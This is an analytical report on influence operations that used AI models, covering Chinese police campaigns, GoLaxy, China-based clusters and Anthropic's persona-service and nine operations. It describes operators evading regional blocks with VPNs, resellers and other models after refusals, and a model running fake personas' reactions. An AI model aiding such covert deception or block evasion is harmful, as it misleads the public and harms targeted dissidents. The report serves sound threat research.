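A threat report can include only misuse that somebody noticed. If a company reports twice as many operations as the year before, operators may have become more active, or the company may have hired more investigators. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures by AI agents, has the same limitation. Its counts depend on who publishes, so they can't show how common failures are. They also can't show how well controls work, because controls that succeed seldom produce an incident to report.

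Developers are unlikely to miss operations at random. An operator who describes a whole campaign to ChatGPT and posts the results on X is easier to catch than one who asks only for translations and sends them to a private group. The known operators would therefore be more careless, and perhaps more dependent on hosted models, than operators in general. Meta acknowledges a similar problem in its monitoring of hacking requests, saying its findings are "shaped by where and how we look".

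Companies also decide which detected cases to publish. Meta aims to report all the covert influence networks it removes, but chooses its other subjects based on severity, new tactics and usefulness to other investigators. OpenAI presents its cases as examples of the threats it has disrupted. Readers can't tell how many investigations the seven cases in its February 2026 report were drawn from, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in how its product appears in them.

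Operators' claims need a different kind of caution. A prompt is direct evidence that someone asked for a translation, but a progress report inside the prompt is only a claim that the work succeeded. A contractor who must post 20 times a day from each account has a reason to tell the boss that every post went out, and Rybar's author had a reason to make the proposed African campaigns look feasible. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement made some claims that OpenAI could match to public posts, and others about events that left no public trace.

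Outsiders can't check most of the prompts because OpenAI generally paraphrases them and publishes only a few redacted screenshots. Code for Africa could establish that Godsin was fake and find his articles, but it had to rely on OpenAI for the claim that ChatGPT had written some of them. Anyone can look for the six Fish Food tweets, but only OpenAI can confirm that they came from a single prompt.

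The February 2026 report doesn't explain why OpenAI withholds the rest of the prompts. Privacy is one likely reason, because the prompts can contain personal details about the people operators harass or defraud. OpenAI redacted such details in its scam cases and blurred comments by unrelated Instagram users. Publishing account data could also show operators which mistakes exposed them, and a prompt that worked could help others misuse the model in the same way.

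These reasons support withholding some records more than withholding all of them. Six of the seven tweets in the Fish Food batch were already public, so releasing the full batch with its creation time would probably have exposed little about anyone else. For more sensitive records, OpenAI could let a few outside researchers, bound by a confidentiality agreement, compare prompts with published posts. Meta's archive already gives vetted researchers access to posts from removed networks, but it doesn't include the prompts that produced them.

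## Chinese police operations: a refusal and what followed

OpenAI's February 2026 report also covers the user who returned to ChatGPT with a progress report on a campaign the model had refused to help plan.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

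The user already had an outline with six parts. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi. They would attack her position on immigration, partly by emailing Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents. They would stir up complaints about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and direct anger at American tariffs to distract from Japan's relations with China. Finally, they would spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

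ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped sending prompts for a while. At the end of October, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered the first five parts of the outline but not Inner Mongolia. In it, the user claimed that the team had asked Japanese influencers for support and had launched a set of hashtags.

One of those hashtags, which translates as "right-wing symbiont", was unusual enough to search for, and OpenAI found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October. It appeared alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effect of tariffs on Japanese farming. One Pixiv account had posted five cartoons, all on October 27, and four were labelled as AI-generated. The cartoons don't seem to have come from OpenAI's models.

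In November, accounts posting the same memes used a new version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese. A YouTube channel had put both versions on copies of one video, so the operators had probably corrected their own wording. Some accounts also began criticising Takaichi in English after she suggested that Japan could offer military help if China attacked Taiwan.

Almost nobody saw the campaign. By November 28, no copy of the YouTube video had more than four views. The most popular image on Pixiv had 108 views, and the tweets typically had no likes, replies or shares. OpenAI didn't rate the campaign on the Breakout Scale, but it fits Category Two.

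### The "cyber special operations"

The Takaichi campaign was a small part of the user's paperwork. The user regularly asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations", a term for covert campaigns against foreign and domestic opponents, especially Chinese dissidents. According to one draft, the user's province had 300 operators, and other reports mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere in China. Ben Nimmo, now a principal investigator at OpenAI, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

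The user mentioned more than 100 tactics. Many were ordinary trolling, such as burying a critical discussion under irrelevant posts. Others aimed to silence individuals. The user claimed that operators had insulted Hui Bo, a dissident on X, until he argued back, and had then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. The user also claimed to have set up dozens of lookalike accounts so that people searching for him would find the fakes.

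Some of the work happened offline. According to the user, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures as if someone else had put them up. Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident who apparently lived in the United States. They also forged documents from an American county court to try to get a social media platform to remove an account or post.

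In one update, the user recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or less than 0.3%, had drawn over 300 shares or comments. The operators probably weren't short of text. Fontanka's reporter heard of a quota of 200 comments a shift in St Petersburg, and at that rate 300 people could write 50,000 posts in one shift. The comparison is rough, since the Chinese operators also worked on domestic platforms and longer posts take more time. Still, a better model would mostly have given this unit more posts that drew little response.

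Harassment can hurt its target without reaching an audience. In reports, the user mentioned dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up. Limiting access to models would do little to prevent this harm, because filing false complaints and opening lookalike accounts take little or no AI. However, the user suggested that operators had supported some complaints with AI-generated screenshots.

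### What OpenAI could confirm

All this information about the wider system came through one ChatGPT account, as CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out. OpenAI looked for public traces of what the user claimed and found them for some of the claims.

| The user's claim | What OpenAI found | What is still unproven |
|---|---|---|
| The team ran the Takaichi campaign | The hashtag and matching memes, on accounts mostly created around late October | The approaches to Japanese influencers |
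| Operators spread a false obituary of Jie Lijian, a living dissident | An X account that posted one in August 2023, when the same rumour spread on the Chinese internet | Who ran the account |
| False complaints led X to restrict Hui Bo's account | X had restricted it by November 29, 2025, and a search returned many imitations | Whether complaints caused the restriction |
| Operators published private details of over 20 dissidents on a website | A site with the same unusual name in its logo, which OpenAI had linked to the Spamouflage network in 2024 | How it affected the dissidents |
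| Operators posed as US immigration officials | No public trace | Whether it happened |
| The province had 300 operators and tried out Chinese AI models | No direct confirmation | The staff numbers and how much they used the models |

The hashtag is the best evidence that the user had inside knowledge. So few people had seen it that an outsider would have been unlikely to find it and put it in a report. One X account also connects the Takaichi campaign to older harassment. It used the hashtag in five tweets on November 19. Its only earlier activity was in January, when it posted nine replies to Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, insulting him and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders.

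Other investigations make the rest more believable. In 2023, Meta attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad and of hacking into their livestreams. The user's unflattering figures are also more credible than the claimed successes, because an official trying to impress a superior has no obvious reason to invent poor results.

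### What the refusal achieved

ChatGPT's refusal to advise on the plan seems to have hindered the operators very little. They had already written an outline and carried out most of it. According to CyberScoop, they probably used another model to prepare the campaign. They may not have needed one, since an organisation with hundreds of staff can plan a set of hostile posts by itself.

The refusal can't have delayed the campaign by much either. The YouTube channel and the Pixiv cartoons date from October 27, less than two weeks after the request, and the operators would have needed some of that time to prepare anyway.

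The refusal may have made the first hashtag more awkward, since a model with good Japanese might have suggested the more natural version at the start. But the user could have asked ChatGPT to check a two-word phrase without mentioning Takaichi, and nothing in that request would have triggered a refusal. At most, the operators had worse wording for a few weeks on posts that hardly anyone saw.

The refusal may not be the reason for the four views on YouTube. Platforms were removing the campaign's accounts at the same time, almost 200 of them in the first few days by the user's count. Many of the accounts OpenAI found were also new, so they had few followers. The unit's other posts had done badly too, with no sign that a refusal had hindered them. Only a comparison with similar campaigns that ChatGPT had helped to plan could show whether its advice would have made a difference.

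There is still a good case for refusing. The user openly asked for help deceiving the public about a politician, and refusing such requests hardly affects legitimate users. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes its models also refusing to write personal attacks on Teacher Li for other accounts in China. A developer can reasonably decline to take part in harassment even when the operators will manage without its help.

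Editing the status reports probably saved the operators a little office work, but it helped investigators much more. The reports contained the hashtag, the names of targets and the tactics used against them, which OpenAI could compare with public posts. If ChatGPT had refused to edit the reports, the user could have used a Chinese model instead, and OpenAI would have known only that someone had once wanted to smear Takaichi.

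An immediate ban in mid-October would have had the same drawback. OpenAI doesn't say when it banned the account, so it isn't clear whether investigators deliberately left it open. Watching an operator for a while is easier to justify when the operator is using the model to correct a report than to write threats. But a polished report might still help a unit that persecutes people win more staff or money.

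OpenAI may not get such a detailed view again. The user seems to have trusted ChatGPT with internal police documents, and by publishing the case, OpenAI gave similar units a reason to keep theirs on their own computers.

### Models on the operators' own computers

According to the user's reports, the operators routinely used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, create content and write internal documents. Most of the models were open-weight and ran locally. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 (from the Chinese company Alibaba) and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, though it had previously caught users in China looking for open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

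"Experimented" could mean anything from a brief trial to daily use, so the report doesn't show how many of the 50,000 posts came from these models. It is also odd that someone whose colleagues had DeepSeek running locally sent sensitive reports to an American company's hosted model. ChatGPT may have edited them better, or the user may have found it more convenient.

Chinese officials can get a local model without technical skills by buying a finished product that includes one. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes a large industry that monitors and steers public opinion for the Chinese state. The industry grew after a 2016 directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding quickly to online criticism. Courts, hospitals, universities and police departments now pay companies to alert them to such criticism. Many of these companies also sell software that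 assigns tasks to paid or volunteer commenters, gives them talking points and tracks who has posted.

Some of the companies have built DeepSeek-R1 into their products or based their own models on it. A company with hundreds of customers can spread the cost of setting up a private model among them, so even a small police department could afford to use one that would be too expensive to set up alone.

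Ohlberg expects language models to help these companies more abroad than at home, because the companies have few employees who write foreign languages well. But most of their systems still depend on people. One company advertises its "smart" commenting system mainly as a way to monitor staff, simplify their tasks and evaluate their performance.

A shortage of chips could limit local models in ways that AI developers' bans can't. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) examines leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that makes internet censorship and monitoring equipment. Geedge's researchers wanted to use language models to combine people's movements, contacts and browsing into profiles that would predict dissent. In 2024, after the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports, they discussed "GPU limitations" and turned to less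 demanding methods. Benson and Goldstein think the restrictions slowed Geedge's researchers down.

Influence operators need far less computing power than that. At DeepSeek's listed price for V4-Flash, 50,000 short posts would cost about 56 cents. Even with another 50 tokens of reasoning for every token posted, the total would be less than $30. Chip restrictions might hold back a system that profiles millions of people, but they are unlikely to stop anyone from filling a comment section with generated posts.

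### The GoLaxy documents

In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to several hundred pages in Chinese. (He is not the Goldstein who tested GPT-3's propaganda.) According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he first took them for spam, and Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist at Vanderbilt, was also sceptical. The pages came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. An employee angry about pay and working conditions had apparently leaked them. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security published them that September.

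The documents describe a Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, with four parts. The first collects news and social media posts to identify political events that concern the Chinese government. The second finds the people and news outlets driving a discussion and profiles their opinions and habits. The third helps staff write replies, for example by rewording one text in several ways. The fourth publishes the material through fake accounts on foreign platforms.

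In a script for presenting GoPro to leaders of the Academy, GoLaxy claimed that more than 50 researchers were working on the system and had prepared several hundred humanlike accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram. A related script listed the Ministry of State Security, military units and the government's Hong Kong and Macau office as users of some of GoLaxy's technology. The presenters also conceded that GoPro did not yet meet the state's needs. They were asking for more support, so they had reason both to talk up what they had built and to admit that it was unfinished.

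The scripts date from around 2020, when China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, and use that law as their main example. The team said it had picked out over 3,000 people prominent in the debate and more than 100 opinion leaders from among 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users. *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), the Salt Lake Tribune's reprint of Goldstein and Benson's New York Times essay, says GoLaxy then used an "army of fake profiles" to correct what it saw as lies. The essay acknowledges that the documents contain no examples of the AI personas' supposed conversations.

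The documents include a report on online opinion in Taiwan dated December 1, 2023, six weeks before the presidential election. GoLaxy counted 634,448 posts and reactions that week and analysed how each party was doing. Most of the report is what a polling or marketing firm might produce, but it ends with advice to mobilise a "cyber army" against the ruling Democratic Progressive Party's claim that its main rival would sell Taiwan out to China. The advice is good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted, but it doesn't show that anyone followed it.

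### Which models GoLaxy used

News coverage has sometimes conflated GoLaxy's older campaigns with its newer technology. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reported that GoLaxy had created personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model, and had allegedly used those personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and against opponents of the Hong Kong law. DeepSeek released that model, R1, in January 2025, so GoLaxy can't have used it in either campaign.

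The connection to DeepSeek comes from GoLaxy's website, where the company said it had added the model to its public platform, according to AI Incident Database's *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), a copy of a New York Times story. The scripts from around 2020 mention automatic writing tools but don't name the model behind them. GoLaxy could plausibly have added R1 to GoPro later, but most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, too early to show it.

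### What GoLaxy denied and what others could establish

GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work on Hong Kong or on elections. It described itself as an independent business with no government affiliation. But after the New York Times asked for comment, the company removed references to its national security work from its website. Goldstein told The Record that a whole section on government relationships disappeared while the researchers watched.

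The deletions undermine the claim of independence, and former US officials told the Times that American spy agencies had confirmed GoLaxy's work with Chinese intelligence. Neither the deletions nor the confirmation shows that GoPro worked. GoLaxy had also collected profiles of at least 117 current and former members of Congress, but the officials had seen no sign of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States.

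Other documents show that some of GoLaxy's products were unfinished. In planning slides for an operation around a Hong Kong legislative election, GoLaxy staff proposed preparing a batch of accounts and adapting existing technology where possible. A March 2024 specification for a separate monitoring system includes detailed displays for following the US presidential election, but lists the requirements for three analysis functions as undecided.

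The clearest example of a campaign GoLaxy carried out needed little advanced AI. During China's Covid lockdowns, the company used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise of the government's pandemic policies, according to the documents the Times reviewed. The campaign doesn't seem to have made much difference, and public opposition eventually forced the government to change its policies.

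Ohlberg reports that researchers who examined the accounts in GoLaxy's files found that they were at an early stage and not yet running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing. This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Goldstein and Benson's 2025 essay, which called AI-driven propaganda "operational, sophisticated and already reshaping" how states manipulate opinion.

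Ohlberg also found signs in the documents that GoLaxy was short of money and struggled to create fake personas on Facebook. Because Western platforms had become good at detecting accounts that post in bulk, the company had to make each persona behave like one person, with its own device and regular hours. This makes the accounts harder to detect but takes more work per account, and a language model that writes the posts removes only part of it.

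## China-based accounts that reached ChatGPT despite a regional block

Chinese police units seem to prefer AI models that run on their own computers, but other operators in China have used ChatGPT. In June 2026, OpenAI reported banning two clusters of accounts, probably in China, whose users had covertly joined American debates about technology. It named the clusters "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". Both groups used VPNs to get around OpenAI's regional block, as Russian and Iranian operators also have.

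### Comments, cartoons and office work

The Data Center Bandwagon operators posed as Americans worried about their electricity bills. OpenAI thinks they were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments, which would make them part of the industry Ohlberg describes. They drew on a regional newspaper's reporting to ask ChatGPT for comments and comic strips about a capacity auction, which sets what power plants earn for being available when demand peaks. The operators blamed AI data centres for the auction's high price, and fake accounts on X posted the comments and comic strips next to links to real news stories.

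The deception was about who was complaining, but the complaint itself had some basis. The auction price had reached its permitted maximum, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

The same operators also wrote for Chinese speakers abroad. In one case, they posed as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers and wrote to a YouTuber, encouraging a former Chinese police officer in the United States to talk about the country's failings. OpenAI thought this tactic was new.

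The Tech and Tariffs operators wanted cartoons that showed Donald Trump but left out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. One operator called their own accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The operators also used the vocabulary of China's police system and asked for risk assessments of protests and petitions. OpenAI could not establish who employed them.

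| Task | Data Center Bandwagon | Tech and Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | Short English comments on electricity prices, messages from invented immigrants | Short English comments on trade and technology, large batches in Chinese, some content in Italian and Japanese |
| Images | Comic strips, text added to generic pictures of the electricity market | Political cartoons |
| Code and systems | Code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms | A concept for a system to monitor online opinion |
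| Data formatting | Extracting usernames, adding and removing links, preparing worksheets | None reported |
| Work reports | Writing and editing, including a report on how to build a following on Facebook | Editing |

When the Data Center Bandwagon operators asked ChatGPT to write personal attacks on the dissident Teacher Li, it refused. When the Tech and Tariffs operators asked for a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data but no advice on collecting it.

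These limits were uneven, as the Tech and Tariffs operators did get batches of comments that harassed Chinese dissidents and repeated antisemitic tropes. OpenAI doesn't explain why its models wrote these but refused to insult Li. The wording of the requests may explain the difference.

Much of the other work fell into what OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls a "gray zone", because people might request the same material for legitimate reasons. For example, a local campaigner might also want a comic strip about electricity prices.

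### Ninety posts and almost no audience

OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) rates the campaign Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. The rating also covers a group of X accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been stolen. These accounts don't seem to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly amplified accounts that had.

OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) does not assign the operation a category. OpenAI found that the operators had posted on several platforms without meaningful breakout, which would be Category Two by Nimmo's definition. But all the data-centre posts the report describes in detail were on X, so Category One might fit that part of the operation.

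In August, X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which were posting about AI and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched a dataset of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill concluded that "no real humans" had seen the posts, some of which OpenAI had already shown in June.

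Linvill's check covers less than a third of the 200 accounts, so the others may have done better. Still, X's suspensions probably limited this campaign more than OpenAI's ban did. The operators had written about keeping credible accounts active for a long time, but the accounts Linvill found had made only a few posts before X removed them.

### Blocks by country, owner and identity

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places it serves, and OpenAI does not publish a list of those it blocks. Anywhere not listed is unsupported, including China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran.

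OpenAI had this policy for some time before enforcing it strictly. In June 2024, it told developers in China that from July it would block their access to its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. The block also covered Hong Kong, as Chen reported in *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) notes that the reason was unclear, though OpenAI had published its first report on influence operations the month before. Alibaba and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, immediately invited OpenAI's customers to switch to their models.

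A block based on location misses a Chinese company that opens an office in another country. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore barred any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever it operates. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) argues that Chinese law can force such businesses to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The rule would apply to a Singapore subsidiary of the Data Center Bandwagon contractor. Anthropic would first have to learn who owned the subsidiary, though, and an employee using a personal account has no reason to name their employer.

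Identity checks could help with that, but neither company requires them of everyone. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires a physical government ID from a supported country to unlock certain models and features, and each person can verify only one account. Someone who fails keeps their existing access, so an operator who only wants to generate comments and cartoons may never have to pass a check.

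Anthropic also checks users' identities selectively. They may have to show a physical ID and take a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic may ban people after verification if they created their accounts in an unsupported location.

A US government order in June 2026 showed how little Anthropic knew about most of its users. The order required the company to keep foreign nationals off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. The government lifted the order on June 30, according to Global Trade Alert's *Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

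### What a leaky block still does

A regional block makes access more expensive in principle, but it adds little to the cost of each post. An operator needs a VPN and a foreign payment method, because OpenAI also blocks users whose payment methods come from unsupported countries. If these cost a team $10 a month and the team produced 1,000 posts in that time, the block would add one cent to the cost of each post.

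Some people in China buy access to Anthropic's models through resellers, who charge as little as a tenth of the official price, according to ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. Some resellers misstate which model they are selling, which *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines.

The block probably hinders companies that build software on OpenAI's models more than individuals who use ChatGPT. A contractor's employee can open ChatGPT through a VPN and lose little if the connection fails for an afternoon. But a company selling commenting software to hundreds of government offices can't sensibly build it on an API that OpenAI might cut off. That may be one reason some of the companies Ohlberg describes chose DeepSeek's model, though their government customers may prefer a Chinese product anyway.

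The block also gives investigators a signal. Someone who writes in Simplified Chinese and connects through a VPN is probably not an influence operator, since many ordinary software developers and researchers in China do the same. But the combination is a reason to look more closely at a suspicious account. It also gives the AI developer grounds to ban the user without having to prove that they deceived anyone.

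The block can also make operators harder to identify. Because the Tech and Tariffs operators used VPNs, OpenAI had to infer who they were from their language and choice of subjects. If access from China were open, a careless operator might connect directly from an office.

Resellers can hide even more. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. One reseller network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of other customers. Anthropic still traced the activity to the three developers through technical records, and some of the accounts shared payment methods. But those developers had sent millions of requests, and an influence operator who needed a few hundred comments would be much harder to pick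 out. A stricter block could therefore hide some operators from the company that runs the model without ending their access to it.

### Why use an American model?

OpenAI called it "ironic" that the operators had used American AI to write about American AI, and said it could not determine why they had. China's open-weight models were free, and running one privately would have kept the operators' work reports from an American company, but there are several plausible reasons for using ChatGPT anyway.

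| Possible reason | Evidence for it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT produced better English or better cartoons | The operators had to pass as Americans and wanted images with text | Americans rate results from ChatGPT and Chinese models for the same prompts, without knowing which is which |
| One service was more convenient | Data Center Bandwagon got comments, images, code and work reports from ChatGPT | OpenAI checks whether staff used the accounts for unrelated office work too |
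| Chinese models avoid sensitive subjects | Both groups targeted dissidents | Researchers compare refusals by subject, using downloaded and hosted versions |
| The teams had no private model | OpenAI mentions none for either group | Someone finds purchasing records or internal reports |
| They used Chinese models as well | Linked X accounts posted text that seems not to have come from OpenAI's models | OpenAI searches its records for a random sample of posts from the whole X network |

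The last possibility would leave much less to explain, since OpenAI sees only the teams that use its models, even if they are few. The linked X accounts are weak evidence for this possibility, because people could have written the posts by hand.

But these teams did put up with a VPN to use ChatGPT. Convenience seems the most likely reason, since much of what they wanted was ordinary office work. Better English seems a less likely reason, because the comments were short and Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. The cartoons might have been a better reason to choose ChatGPT.

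Censorship in Chinese models could explain why the operators used ChatGPT for some of their work on dissidents. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. Such a model could be hard to use for writing about Teacher Li. But censorship wouldn't explain the comments on electricity prices, and ChatGPT also refused to attack Li.

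OpenAI's ban would have hurt the operators most if they relied on ChatGPT for cartoons they could not get elsewhere.

### OpenAI's stake in the debate

OpenAI depends on new data centres, so it benefits if people think opposition to them comes from China. Its report also came at a convenient time. Days earlier, industry groups were accusing China-linked accounts of stirring up the opposition, as Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes. On the day OpenAI published it, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on the debate.

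Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. TechSpot also objected to OpenAI writing that the operators "claimed" data centres were raising electricity prices. Bloomberg had found increases of up to 267% in areas near data centres.

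OpenAI called the debate over data centres legitimate and the public's concerns real, and found no sign that the China-based operators had changed anyone's mind. "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate," Nimmo told reporters, according to NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. A Gallup poll had found 71% of Americans opposed to data centres in their communities.

OpenAI's findings, which concerned fake accounts posting comments, are also much narrower than the claims by some investors and officials that foreign money was paying for local protests. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, accused two organisations there of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it. He said one of them, a nonprofit, had received millions of dollars, but it reported revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, close to its average for the past decade.

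Outside researchers mostly agree with OpenAI's modest assessment. The analytics company Graphika had tracked the debate for a year and concluded that Americans were leading it, according to WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. FDD, a Washington think tank, took the threat more seriously, and its *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) called data centres "a ripe topic for foreign interference". That may well be true, since operators often choose subjects that people are already angry about, but it doesn't mean the interference worked.

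The conflict of interest probably affected OpenAI's emphasis more than its facts. The company has published other failed operations, including the one against Sanae Takaichi, so reporting this one wasn't unusual. But it gave the two clusters their own report and presented them as a warning about threats to "US technological leadership". OpenAI was also both investigating the operation and a target of its false stories about stolen data.

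Linvill's search independently supports OpenAI's claims that the data-centre posts existed and that they failed. It can't confirm that a contractor for provincial governments was responsible, because the evidence for that is in OpenAI's records.

More data from X would help settle how large the campaign was. DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that Twitter gave researchers 705,864 tweets from six Chinese and Iranian networks in October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company. About 84% of the tweets had no likes. X has published no comparable data on the 200,000 accounts it announced in August 2026, and DiResta complains that politicians are already describing all of them as opponents of American data centres.

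## Claude in a persona service and in state propaganda offices

In most of the cases so far, operators had a model write content and then decided themselves where to post it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a commercial influence service that used Claude for both steps. The operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for several clients, and Claude chose how each account should react to other people's posts.

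### How the persona service worked

Each account had a persona with its own political views. Claude decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore another user's post, depending on the client's aims. It wrote any comments in the persona's voice and language. It also wrote prompts for two popular image generators and evaluated the pictures they produced. The operator had the accounts respond with humour and sarcasm when someone accused them of being bots, according to The Hacker News (2025).

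Software has to supply a persona's details with each request because the model doesn't retain them between requests. The operator kept these details in a record for each persona, in JSON, a structured format that CopyCop's software also used. The record covered the persona's attributes, the account's past activity and the themes it was supposed to promote. A hypothetical persona who complained about her landlord in March would therefore still be a tenant in April, on both Facebook and X. The operator could also change a theme across many accounts at once.

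Musser's cost model leaves out this kind of work. Suppose each of 100 accounts considers 50 posts a day, and a person needs 20 seconds to read a post and choose a reaction. That is about 28 hours of work a day, enough for three or four full-time employees, not counting time spent writing comments. Anthropic didn't publish the service's real volume or staffing, so outsiders can't calculate what it saved.

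The service ran at least four campaigns. According to The Hacker News, its accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as a better place to do business and criticised European regulation. They discussed energy security with Europeans and cultural identity with Iranians, supported Albanian figures, and backed politicians and development projects in Kenya. A single government is unlikely to want all of this, so this is good evidence that the operator had several clients.

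Anthropic reported that the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but this may not indicate much influence. Liking a post counts as engaging with its author, so 100 accounts could engage with 30,000 others if each liked posts by 300 different users. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the number of people who replied. None of the content went viral, but the operator wanted long-lasting accounts and mostly promoted moderate views.

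Anthropic could not identify the clients. The themes resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but the company found no confirmation that a state was involved. Someone running a persona service has to tell the model what a client wants, but has no reason to mention who is paying. A government that buys influence from a contractor therefore hides its role from the AI developer as well as from the public.

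To find the service, investigators used automated classifiers, summaries of many exchanges, and Clio, an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations. Looking at many conversations together makes sense when a single request might look like marketing or a game. Anthropic then banned the operator. But the personas, their records and their accounts on X and Facebook were presumably outside Anthropic's control, so the operator could have connected the same software to another model. Choosing among four reactions and writing a short comment doesn't seem to require an especially good model.

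### Nine operations in nine months

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators in its nine influence cases range from one person with a script to government institutions.

| Operation | Who ran it | Automation | How it came to light | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state offices | People working for three propaganda institutions | People directed the work, using manuals and persona systems they could reuse | Internal investigation | Three |
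| UAE campaign | One operator linked to government officials | A standing instruction file guided hundreds of sessions | Internal investigation | Three |
| Central African radio | A Russian-speaking media coordinator in Bangui | Daily requests based on templates | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Four |
| Russian state media | Individuals using four accounts | Staff and contractors used Claude for editing and writing | Internal detection | None given |
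| LKM news sites | A French advertising agency | Software requested articles in a fixed format | Investigation of operations in the region | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | An Istanbul technology company | Software managed fake accounts and rewrote news | Internal detection | Two |
| Kenyan posts | An unidentified marketer | Repeated requests for 50 posts at a time | Tip from OpenAI | One |
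| Bangladeshi fake news | One man | Scripts requested stories and scheduled videos | Internal investigation | Three |
| Iranian opposition network | People linked to an exiled movement | A shared agent with long-term memory | Internal investigation | Two |

Anthropic banned the accounts in all nine cases and shared technical details of several operations with other companies.

### Claude as office staff

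The Iranian users worked in or for a provincial Islamic Propaganda Office, the Bina Cultural Observatory and the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which manages cultural attachés abroad. They asked Claude for campaign plans, persona systems and manuals for running their operations. Much of this drew on "explanatory jihad", a state doctrine that makes propaganda a religious and strategic duty. One set of documents outlined a nine-part programme of influence abroad and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral.

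Some of the work was covert. A user at the culture organisation wrote that attachés ought "not to be the narrator, but the director" of a story. The propaganda office at a seminary in Mashhad ran a "command room" with a content factory called Catapult, which republished security service reports through personas with no visible link to the services. During the 2026 war between Iran, Israel and the United States, the Bina network attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including RAND and Brookings. The users worked for audiences at home and abroad in six languages and planned to expand to 20.

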